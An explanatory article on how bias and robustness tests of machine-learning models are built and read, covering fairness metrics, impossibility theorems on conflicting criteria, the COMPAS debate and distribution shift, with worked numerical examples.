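# Bias and robustness test reporting for machine-learning models: what the results establish and what they miss

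## What bias tests and robustness tests measure

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its rule for answering from a large set of examples. Such models rank job applications, estimate the chance that a patient has a disease or that a defendant will be arrested again, match faces and write text. Developers, auditors and regulators test them in two main ways. A bias test compares how a model treats different groups of people. A robustness test measures how much worse a model performs when its inputs or its surroundings change. Both usually produce a few published numbers, most of them averages.

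A model's average performance can differ from its performance on every group tested. In an invented example that Google uses to teach developers, a model looks for tumours in the records of 500 women and 500 men. It finds 16 of the 22 tumours (72.7%), but this includes 10 of 11 among the women (90.9%) and only 6 of 11 among the men (54.5%). Researchers use the term disaggregated evaluation for computing a model's performance separately for each subgroup. A subgroup can be any part of the tested population, such as men, men over 70, or photographs taken in poor light.

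Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is even less useful here. It is high for both groups, 99.6% for the women and 98.4% for the men, because nearly everyone in the sample is healthy and the model rarely errs on healthy people. A program that reported no tumour for all 1,000 patients would score 97.8%.

### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

Some models answer yes or no to whether a person has a particular outcome, such as a tumour or a future loan default. Once the true outcome is known, each answer belongs to one of four categories. A true positive (TP) is a correct yes, and a true negative (TN) is a correct no. A false positive (FP), or false alarm, is a yes for someone who does not have the outcome. A false negative (FN), or miss, is a no for someone who does. The confusion matrix is a table of the number of answers in each category.

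Almost every rate in a bias report is a fraction made from those counts, and the thing to watch is the denominator.

- Accuracy is (TP + TN) / everyone.
- The true positive rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is TP / (TP + FN): of the people who have the outcome, the share the model finds.
- The false positive rate is FP / (FP + TN): of the people who lack the outcome, the share the model wrongly flags.
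- The positive predictive value, or precision, is TP / (TP + FP): of the people the model flags, the share who have the outcome.
- The selection rate is (TP + FP) / everyone.
- The base rate is (TP + FN) / everyone. It belongs to the group and would be the same with no model at all.

Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which makes it of little use to either a patient or a doctor. A patient with a tumour has reason to care about the true positive rate, while a doctor deciding whether to act on an alert cares more about precision. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, list the equal weighting of errors among six assumptions that people make, often without noticing, when they take test accuracy as a sign that a model is fit for a job. They call another "input myopia". The evaluator compares the model's answer with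 the truth but ignores the input, and so loses the chance to see which inputs led to errors.

Many models give a score instead of a yes or no, and the user picks a threshold above which the score counts as yes. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so each threshold has its own confusion matrix. Because error rates depend on both the model and the threshold, a report that gives them without the threshold is incomplete.

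### The main fairness criteria

A fairness criterion requires a specified quantity to be equal across groups. In the formulas below, $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), $S$ the score, and $A$ the group, which is either $a$ or $b$.

- Demographic parity: the model selects the same share of every group. $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$
- Equal opportunity: the true positive rate is the same in every group. $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=b)$
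- Equalized odds: the true positive rate and the false positive rate are both the same in every group. $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b)$ for $y=0$ and $y=1$
- Predictive parity: among the people the model flags, the same share has the outcome in every group. $P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=b)$
- Calibration within groups: among people with a score of 30%, about 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score, in each group separately. $P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=b) = s$

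Demographic parity is the only one of these tests that doesn't use the true outcomes. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to it on two grounds. A lender could pass by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other at the same rate. And a perfectly accurate model would fail if base rates differed between the groups. The paper proposes equalized odds and equal opportunity instead, which a perfectly accurate model always passes.

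Equal opportunity makes most sense when a positive prediction benefits the person. In lending, for example, it means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. As *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out, it ignores false positives, which makes it a poor guide where a false positive means someone loses a job or their liberty.

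The names of these metrics are inconsistent. Equalized odds is also called separation, disparate mistreatment and error rate balance, and "calibration" has at least two meanings. The definition above follows Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, who require the score to equal the actual frequency. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, requires only that a given score carry the same risk in both groups. If half of the people with a score of 30% turn out to have the outcome, in group $a$ and group $b$ alike, that score meets Chouldechova's definition but not the stricter one. So it is worth checking the formula behind any claim that a model is "calibrated" or "fair".

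Employers and their auditors usually express demographic parity as an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. The "four-fifths rule" in the 1978 US federal guidelines treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look closer. In December 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces US law against job discrimination, approved a final rule that rescinds the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The vote was 2–1, and employers remain liable under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act for practices with a disparate impact, as TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* notes. Other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines, according to the EEOC's summary of its plan, which the National Law Review quoted before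 the vote. The 0.8 threshold will probably remain a convention in test reports for some time.

### One model, two groups

The table below illustrates this with an invented model and two groups of 1,000 people. Half of group A and a fifth of group B have the outcome. In each group, the model finds 60% of the true cases, and 80% of its positive predictions are correct.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
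|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| True positives | 300 | 120 | 420 |
| False negatives | 200 | 80 | 280 |
| False positives | 75 | 30 | 105 |
| True negatives | 425 | 770 | 1,195 |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 72.5% | 89% | 80.75% |
| Selection rate | 37.5% | 15% | 26.25% |
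| False positive rate | 15% | 3.75% | 8.1% |

The model passes equal opportunity and predictive parity, so its developer could truthfully say that it finds true cases equally well in both groups and that its alarms are equally trustworthy. It fails three other comparisons. Accuracy differs by 16.5 points between the groups, and neither group's accuracy matches the overall figure of 80.75%. The selection rates give an impact ratio of 15 / 37.5 = 0.40, half of the old four-fifths threshold, so the model fails demographic parity. It also fails equalized odds, because people in group A who lack the outcome are four times as likely to get a false alarm as their counterparts in group B.

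Which group the model disadvantages depends on what a "yes" leads to. If it leads to a job interview, the low selection rate disadvantages group B. If it leads to a fraud investigation, the model disadvantages group A, which faces most of the investigations and most of the false alarms. The table alone doesn't show which group is disadvantaged, because the counts are identical in both cases.

When base rates differ between groups, a model cannot satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds except in special cases such as perfect prediction, so the conflicting results in the table do not depend on contrived numbers. Calibration is a separate property, and the table cannot be used to check it because that requires the model's scores, while the table contains only yes-or-no answers.

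### How a robustness test works

A robustness test measures how much a fixed model's performance drops when the data change. The tester first computes a rate, such as accuracy, on in-distribution data, which come from the same source as the training examples. The tester then chooses a shift, meaning a specific way in which the new data will differ, and makes or collects data with that difference. Finally, the tester runs the same model on the new data and reports the drop, which is 21 points if accuracy falls from 92% to 71%. The tester does not retrain the model between the two measurements, because the result would then show how well the training method adapts instead of how well this model handles the shift.

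Testers get their changed data in several ways, and the resulting numbers mean different things. The easiest way is to corrupt inputs whose right answers are already on file, for example by blurring a photograph, adding static to a recording or putting typing errors into a sentence. The tester then knows exactly what changed and can adjust how much. Another way is to use data from a new source, such as another hospital, another make of camera or a later year. Hutchinson and colleagues mention a language model trained on texts about earthquakes and tested on texts about floods. Data from a new source are closer to real life, where several things usually change at once, but this makes a drop in performance hard to trace to a cause. Somebody also has to establish the right answers for the new data.

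Testers use rewording mostly on language models. They ask the same question in different words and check whether the answer stays the same. A model can fail this test even if its average score is the same for both wordings, because it may get different questions right each time.

To create an adversarial input, an attacker searches for a change, perhaps too small for a person to notice, that makes a particular model fail. Because the attacker has no reason to choose changes at random, a good score under random noise is weak evidence of how the model will perform under attack. A good result against one attack mainly shows that this particular search found few failures with the effort used.

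Statisticians sort shifts by what changes in the data, whatever the tester did to produce them. Write $p$ for the old data and $q$ for the new, with $x$ as the input and $y$ as the right answer. The table of shifts in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) has four main entries:

| Shift | What changes | What stays | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the inputs: $q(x) \neq p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | A clinic's patients are older, but risk at each age is the same |
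| Label shift | the base rate: $q(y) \neq p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | Flu becomes common, with the same symptoms as before |
| Concept shift | the right answer for a given input: $q(y \mid x) \neq p(y \mid x)$ | $p(x)$ | A bank starts to count a loan as in default after 30 days, not 90 |
| Subpopulation shift | the mix of subgroups | the data within each subgroup | A hiring tool moves to a region with more older applicants |

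Surveys such as *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) describe concept shift as the hardest of these to deal with. The relation the model learned between inputs and answers no longer holds, and inputs that look familiar won't reveal the change. According to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), language researchers use "out-of-distribution" for any test in which the inputs, the relation between inputs and answers, or both have changed. The term alone therefore gives a reader very little idea of how a model was tested.

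The worked table shows why the choice of rate matters in these tests too. If a label shift lowers group A's base rate from 50% to 10%, the cases within each class still look the same, so the model still finds 60% of the positives and wrongly flags 15% of the negatives. Among 1,000 people, that gives 60 true positives and 135 false positives. Precision falls from 80% to 31%, but accuracy rises from 72.5% to 82.5%, so a report that tracked only accuracy would record an improvement.

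A subpopulation shift can change overall accuracy without any change in how the model treats anyone. Overall accuracy is 75.8% in a town where 80% of people belong to group A and 85.7% in one where 80% belong to group B. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms covariate shift and label shift to describe differences between groups within a single dataset. On that view, comparing groups A and B is a robustness test in which the shift is group membership.

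### Three inferences from a test result

A bias or robustness test shows how a model behaved on particular inputs. Acting on the result requires further inference, usually in three steps: from the sample to the tested population, from that population to the setting where the model will be used, and from the measured quantity to the harm of concern.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test contains only a selection of those questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized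 accuracy, so the model that scores higher on the test may be no better at the subject.

Results for subgroups are less certain because subgroups are smaller. Google's tumour example has 11 women and 11 men with tumours. The gap in recall is 36 percentage points, but Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small tables, gives a p-value of 0.15, so the gap could be due to chance. Readers need error bars to see this. Hutchinson and colleagues examined 195 papers with model evaluations, published at leading language and image research conferences between 2017 and 2021, and found error bars in only 26.

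More data from the same source, such as one hospital, narrows the error bars but does not help show whether the results will hold where the model is used. Of the same 195 papers, 175 tested models on data from the same distribution as the training data, and 53 used data from a different one (some did both). Testing on the same distribution is reasonable for a researcher comparing two learning methods, but much less so for a hospital deciding whether to buy a model. Where the model is used, people also override it, rely on it too heavily or change their behaviour because of it.

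Newer work has not closed this gap. In a 2026 comment on a NIST draft, researchers at Princeton University reported testing 14 leading AI models on 12 measures of reliability, over more than 500 benchmark runs. They call their findings preliminary but consistent with field reports that AI agents do worse in deployment than on benchmarks. NIST's ARIA programme supplements model testing with red-teaming, in which people try to make the system misbehave, and field testing with human users in realistic settings. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* says the programme aims to find effects that developers may not anticipate.

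Statistics alone cannot show that a measured quantity captures the harm it is meant to represent. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, distinguish a construct, which people care about but cannot observe directly, from the observable quantity that stands in for it. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score defendants, is supposed to measure the risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years", but an arrest is not the same as a crime. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the arrest data that a tester treats as the truth are skewed, and so is every rate calculated from them. The model could then satisfy equalized odds exactly and still treat people differently for the same conduct.

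Even something as simple as income can be measured badly. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month, so £1,000 paid on March 30 and another £1,000 paid on April 29 could count as a monthly income of £2,000, and the claimant could lose money they needed.

The construct is often even vaguer for language models. Evaluators may have paid workers label outputs as stereotyping or not without first defining stereotyping, which *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) describes as a common root of complaints about such tests. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that a conclusion needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured. A high score on olympiad mathematics is fair evidence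 that a model can do textbook algebra, but poor evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Similarly, if a model gives few stereotyped answers to a fixed list of questions, that may be fair evidence about how it would answer similar questions. Concluding that it would rank job applicants fairly would take much more evidence.

A measure can also work for one group and not another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a measure valid in one condition may not be equivalent in another, and that evaluators have to test for this separately. This requirement is awkward for bias tests because they compare groups, and a table of error rates doesn't show whether anyone met it.

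Finally, the harm depends on what people do with the model's output. Pfohl and colleagues hold that fairness concerns how a policy that uses the model affects outcomes, and is not a property of the model by itself. Chouldechova gives two examples. In some US courts, a high-risk score can mean a longer sentence. The federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment is meant to direct efforts at reducing risk, so a high score may bring help. The same false positive rate would reflect wrongful punishment in the first setting and unneeded support in the second.

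## What mathematics proves about fairness criteria

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a risk score that courts use for defendants, and concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Among those who did reoffend, it rated Black people as low risk about half as often as white people. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that ProPublica had used the wrong test. About the same share of Black and white defendants rated high risk went on to reoffend, a property called predictive parity. Flores and colleagues, who also criticised the investigation, pointed to calibration, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same risk of reoffending for Black and white defendants.

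Chouldechova checked these claims on a sample of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants from ProPublica's data, which cover people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Both sides' factual claims were accurate. COMPAS scores, which run from 1 to 10, were roughly calibrated and met predictive parity when the cutoff for "high risk" was 4 or higher. But error rates differed by race at every cutoff. Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff of 4 was too low and preferred 7, but large gaps remained at 7.

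### Why equal precision gives unequal false alarms

Chouldechova's explanation is an equation that follows from the four counts and holds for any yes-or-no model and any group. In a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$, $pN$ have the outcome and $(1-p)N$ do not. FPR is the false positive rate, PPV is the positive predictive value, and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of true cases that the model misses.

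1. The model finds $TP = (1-FNR)\,pN$ of the true cases.
2. Since $PPV = TP/(TP+FP)$, the number of false alarms is $FP = TP\,(1-PPV)/PPV$.
3. Dividing $FP$ by the $(1-p)N$ people who lack the outcome gives the false positive rate:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

The first factor is the odds of the outcome in the group, and the other two describe the model. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the ratio of their false positive rates must equal the ratio of their odds.

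The invented model has a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 40% in both groups, so the product of the last two factors is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. Group A has a base rate of 50%, so its odds are 1 and its false positive rate is 15%. Group B has a base rate of 20%, so its odds are 0.25 and its false positive rate is 3.75%.

In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, which gives odds of 1.04 and 0.64. Any score with equal PPV and equal FNR between the groups would therefore have had a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants, however it was built. ProPublica's ratio was nearer 2. One reason is that COMPAS missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended, and at the same PPV, correctly flagging more reoffenders also means wrongly flagging more people who don't reoffend. The 51% and 39% are also rates of recorded rearrest,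 so any skew in policing affects the false positive rates calculated from them.

A developer can shift the mismatch from one measure to another but can't remove it. If the developer of the invented model wanted both groups to have group B's false positive rate of 3.75%, with PPV still at 80%, the model would have to find only 15% of group A's true cases, missing 425 of 500 people instead of 200. If the developer instead applied group A's error rates to group B, group B would have 120 false positives alongside its 120 true positives, and its PPV would drop from 80% to 50%.

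*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that the conflict between predictive parity and equalized odds disappears if a model has no true positives or no false positives. For example, a model with no false positives can miss 40% of true cases in each group and still satisfy both criteria, though few real models come close to having no false positives.

Chouldechova also calculated how the gap affects sentences under a simple rule that gives the longest term the guidelines allow to everyone rated high-risk and the shortest to everyone else. For people who would not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between two groups is the difference between the two terms multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With terms of 12 and 24 months and the invented model's gap of 11.25 percentage points, people in group A who would not reoffend get sentences 1.35 months longer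 on average than those in group B.

The equation concerns predictive parity, which a calibrated score can fail to satisfy. Suppose a court treats a score of 50% or more as high risk, and only the scores 50% and 90% occur above that line. If half of group A's high-risk people have each score, 70% of them will reoffend. If nine in ten of group B's high-risk people have the lower score and the rest have the higher one, 54% of them will reoffend. Each score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups, but the groups have different proportions of people at each score. Because calibration does not require predictive parity, there is some room to combine it with equal error rates. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar showed in 2021 that a calibrated score can support a yes-or-no rule with equal error rates, and gave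 the exact conditions.

### The theorem about average scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result about the scores themselves, with no threshold involved. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who lack the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

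All three criteria can hold at once only if the data allow perfect prediction or the two groups have equal base rates. In the second case, giving everyone the base rate as a score satisfies all three, but that score can't be used to tell people apart.

The proof needs little more than averages. If a calibrated score gives 30% to 100 people in a group, then 30 of them have the outcome, and their scores also add up to 30. Adding up over all the scores, the total in a group equals the number of its members who have the outcome, so the group's average score equals its base rate $p$. Now let $x$ be the average score of people without the outcome and $y$ the average score of people with it. The group's average score is a weighted mix of the two:

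$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \quad\text{or}\quad (1-p)\,x = p\,(1-y)$$

The balance conditions require $x$ and $y$ to be the same in both groups. In group A, where the base rate is 50%, the equation becomes $x = 1-y$. In group B, where it is 20%, the equation becomes $x = (1-y)/4$. Both equations can hold only when $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, which is perfect prediction. For example, if people with the outcome had an average score of 0.7 in both groups, people without it would have to average 0.3 in group A and 0.075 in group B.

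The argument applies to scores from any source, including a neural network, a points table on paper and a judge's own estimates. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up.

Demographic parity conflicts with the other criteria too. A group's selection rate is $p \times TPR + (1-p) \times FPR$, where TPR is the true positive rate. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by $(TPR - FPR)$. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves that this product is zero only when the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. A model with TPR equal to FPR flags people who have the outcome at the same rate as people who don't, so it does no better than random selection. Calibration rules out demographic parity more directly. It requires each group's average score to equal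 its base rate, so unequal base rates mean unequal average scores.

| Pair of criteria | What can satisfy both when base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | Only a model whose answers carry no information about the outcome |
| Equalized odds, at every threshold, and calibration | Only a perfect score |
| Demographic parity, at every threshold, and calibration | Nothing |

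Demographic parity limits a model's accuracy when base rates differ, even if no other fairness criterion is imposed. If a model selects 35% of group A, where 50% have the outcome, and 35% of group B, where 20% do, it must be wrong about at least 15% of each group. Zhao and Gordon proved that under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates always add up to at least the difference in base rates, a result that *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) restates.

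A model can meet some fairness criteria at the same time. One that flags 200 people in group A and 200 in group B, 160 of them correctly in each group, meets both demographic parity and predictive parity. But it finds 32% of the true cases in group A and 80% in group B, so few people would call it fair to both. *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, a 2025 journal article, identifies which of seven common definitions a yes-or-no classifier can satisfy together.

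The proofs that fairness criteria conflict treat base rates as fixed, but *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* drops that assumption. In its model, people decide whether to comply with a rule partly based on how the classifier will treat them, so the choice of classifier affects the base rates. Some classifiers can then achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity, even when the groups face quite different costs. The proof shows only that such classifiers exist within the model, and it offers little to an auditor reviewing last year's decisions, because the base rates for those decisions are already fixed.

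### How much the conflict matters when small gaps are acceptable

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, object that hardly anyone needs exact equality. They suggest that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. Chouldechova's equation shows how much allowing such a gap can help. In the table below, the invented model's PPV stays at 80% and its FNR at 40% in both groups, and only the base rates change.

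| Base rates | False positive rates | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 20% | 15.0% and 3.75% | 11.25 points | 4.0 |
| 51% and 39% (as in Broward County) | 15.6% and 9.6% | 6.0 points | 1.6 |
| 30% and 25% | 6.4% and 5.0% | 1.4 points | 1.3 |

With base rates of 30% and 25%, a model that cannot meet all the criteria exactly can still come within 1.4 percentage points, which is less than the sampling error in many audits. The gap also depends on precision (PPV). At a PPV of 60%, the gap in the Broward County row would be 16 points instead of 6.

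Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved an approximate version of their theorem. If a score meets the three conditions to within a small error, the data must be close to allowing perfect prediction or close to having equal base rates. As the error shrinks to zero, the data must approach one of these cases exactly. Matsui Smola and Smola give a version that is easier to use. If a calibrated score meets both balance conditions to within a tolerance $\tau$, then in each group the average distance between a person's score and the true outcome (1 or 0) is at most $\tau$ divided by the difference in base rates.

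With Broward County's 12-point difference, a tolerance of 1 point would require an average distance of 0.08 or less, far beyond any known method of predicting rearrest. A tolerance of 5 points requires only 0.42, and giving every white defendant the base rate of 39% would already achieve 0.48. The theorem's constraint therefore goes from severe to mild as the tolerance increases from a small fraction of the difference in base rates to a similar size.

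Bell and colleagues derive their own formula for a slightly different set of metrics, with accuracy in place of PPV. Accuracy is a weighted mix of the two kinds of success, $(1-FNR)\,p + (1-FPR)(1-p)$. They write this for both groups, subtract, and allow the groups to differ by up to $\gamma$ in accuracy, in FNR and in FPR. The result simplifies to a condition on the error rates in one of the groups:

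$$|FNR - FPR| \le \frac{2\gamma}{|p_1 - p_2|}$$

With a tolerance of 5 points and base rates 20 points apart, FNR and FPR can differ by as much as 50 points, and three quarters of all possible combinations of the two meet the condition. This is less impressive than it looks, because an imperfect model can meet the condition even with no tolerance, when it reduces to $FNR = FPR$. For example, a model that gets 10% of each class wrong is 90% accurate at any base rate. Equal PPV is the hard requirement, and Bell and colleagues found no simple formula for it.

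Bell and colleagues used a computer search that varied every rate in steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV that fit within the tolerance, over all pairs of base rates. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, there were many combinations when the base rates were less than 20 points apart, and the most when both were near 50%. They call these combinations "feasible models", but each is only a set of rates that is arithmetically possible, and a learning algorithm may not be able to produce a model with those rates.

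They also ran experiments on five real datasets, covering Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese pupils, Taiwanese borrowers, Bangladeshi diabetes patients and respondents to a US census survey. From these they made 32 pairings of an outcome with a trait such as sex or race. For each pairing, they used an optimisation program to look for a way to select a fixed share of the people so that FPR, FNR and PPV in each group were between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group, with no loss of overall precision. The program found a solution for every share tested in 15 pairings, for some shares in 14, and for none in 3.

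Bell and colleagues used ratios here because a tolerance in points is too forgiving when rates are low. False positive rates of 0.2% and 4% would pass a 5-point test, although one is 20 times the other. Ratios also help to explain the failures. One failure was the Ukrainian language exam by sex, where the base rates of 4.3% and 10.7% differ by only 6.4 points but by a factor of 2.5. The base rates for commuting time by race differ by 20.6 points, yet the program still found suitable lists covering between 5% and 55% of people. Even the 1.4-point gap in the table fails this stricter standard because its ratio is 1.29, although small adjustments to PPV or FNR would bring it within range.

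The experiments have two weaknesses. First, the program selected people using their true outcomes, which a real model doesn't have. This established that a fair list existed, but Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that could produce one. Second, the FNR test is easy to pass when the list is short. If a model finds 3% of true cases in one group and 10% in the other, the FNRs are 97% and 90%, well within the permitted ratio. Yet true cases in the second group are more than three times as likely to get whatever the list provides.

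Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with trained models in 2025 or 2026. Dai and Xiao agree with Bell and colleagues but add no test of their own. They also say the original study used 18 datasets, when it reports five. They argue that different metrics express different moral views, so dropping the ones that conflict leaves some of those views out of the evaluation. They want developers to keep conflicting metrics and state how much inconsistency they will accept. That seems right for reporting, since publishing six numbers takes little more work than publishing one, but it doesn't tell a developer which gap to close first.

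The closest thing to a recent test is a proof by Matsui Smola and Smola about demographic parity and equalized odds. They define a model's total gap as the difference in selection rates between groups plus the larger of the differences in true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). They prove that this total must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by TPR minus FPR, a measure of how informative the model's answers are. In their US census data, the shares of men and women with high incomes differ by about 20 points, so a model with a TPR 50 points above its FPR must have a total gap of at least about 10 points.

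They then trained three kinds of model meant to strip group information from the data, using that dataset, COMPAS and Californian census records. Most of these models were much less informative than the limit allows for models with the same gaps between groups. A simpler method, which picks a separate and partly random threshold for each group, reached the limit over part of the range. Approximate fairness on these two criteria is therefore possible in practice, but popular methods lose more information than necessary to achieve it.

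### Why a longer checklist cannot certify fairness

Developers who respond to these conflicts by checking more criteria can never check enough of them, according to Matsui Smola and Smola's main theorem. The theorem covers criteria that take some function of a person's features, such as whether the model selects them, and require its average to be the same in two groups. If the groups have different distributions of features, such as age, income or past convictions, then whatever finite list of these criteria they satisfy, there is always another that they violate.

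The proof represents the difference between the groups as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. The groups satisfy a criterion when the arrow is at right angles to the criterion's direction. If they satisfy every criterion on the list, the arrow still has some length because the groups differ, and the direction it points in is another criterion, which they fail. For example, two groups of borrowers might have the same mean income but a different spread. If the spread also matches, the incomes may be skewed differently, and so on. Unlike the older theorems, this one holds even when base rates are equal.

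A finite list of criteria can settle whether the groups match if a feature takes only finitely many values. For a yes-or-no decision, comparing selection rates is enough. Even where the theorem applies, a few well-chosen criteria can account for most of the difference between the groups. On the COMPAS data, the two best criteria left about 10% of the squared distance unaccounted for. Reaching that level took 12 criteria on the income data for men and women, and 30 on the Californian records.

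The theorem's weak point is its premise that any remaining difference between the groups' data is "unfairness". A lender that approves every applicant treats everyone identically. But if the men and women who apply differ in their working hours, the theorem implies that the lender still violates some criterion, because a criterion can concern the applicants' features without involving the lender's decision.

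The premise would also fail if skewed policing made two groups' arrest records match even though their conduct differed. Every comparison of the records would pass, but the unfairness would remain.

Matsui Smola and Smola accept in an appendix that whether a difference matters for a decision depends on the application. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to an open-source testing toolkit, explains that using demographic parity to measure fairness rests on assumptions, for example that the dataset represents the real world poorly. A performance gap is also inconclusive, since even the best possible model can have one.

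The theorem does have a practical use when a model's score replaces the features. A score that can take any value between 0 and 1 has infinitely many thresholds, and equal error rates at a few of them don't guarantee equal error rates at the others. An agency that buys the model and sets its own threshold has to test again at that threshold.

### How often metrics disagree in practice

The theorems prove that metrics can conflict, but there is much less evidence on how often they do in real evaluations. In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, Alsayed (2026) tried to measure this with a "Fairness Disagreement Index", which compares how different metrics score and rank the same groups and is 0 when they agree perfectly. Alsayed tested two face-recognition models on a standard set of photographs. The index was 1.10 to 1.14 for one model and 0.99 to 1.05 for the other, which the paper describes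 as substantial disagreement.

The result is too weak to rely on. The photographs had no demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names into A to F, G to L, M to R, and S to Z. In the paper's results table, the four groups have the same order from best to worst on accuracy, FPR and FNR. Some figures are also incompatible. Accuracy always lies between $1-FPR$ and $1-FNR$, so a group with an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 3% must have an accuracy of at least 95%, but the table gives 90%.

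The problem may be in the index itself. Applied to that table, Alsayed's formula gives about 0.02 if groups are ranked from best to worst on every metric, and about 0.9 if they are ranked from highest to lowest value, which pairs high accuracy with high error. The published values could therefore come largely from a failure to reverse one scale. This is only a guess, because they were calculated at other thresholds.

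*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates, one of the two exceptions in the Kleinberg theorem. The usual metrics then appeared to show parity. But a disparity of about 10% remained when measured against data from an audit study, because resampling had changed the records without removing the unequal treatment.

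*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports gaps in both demographic parity and equalized odds for each of its eight domains, because a single metric can hide the trade-off. Reporting both also makes it harder to choose the better-looking metric after seeing the results.

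## When a gap between groups is evidence of a fault

Even the best possible model can perform worse for one group than another, because outcomes in the first group may be harder to predict. The impossibility theorems show that unequal base rates cause some gaps, but gaps also arise when base rates are equal.

Two invented groups, C and D, each have 1,000 people and a base rate of 50%. In group C, half the people have a 10% risk of the outcome and half have a 90% risk. In group D, half have a 40% risk and half have a 60% risk. A model estimates each person's risk exactly and outputs yes when it is above 50%.

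| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 500 | 500 |
| True positives | 450 | 300 |
| False positives | 50 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The last row is the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC in medical papers). It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. AUC is popular in medicine because it doesn't require a threshold.

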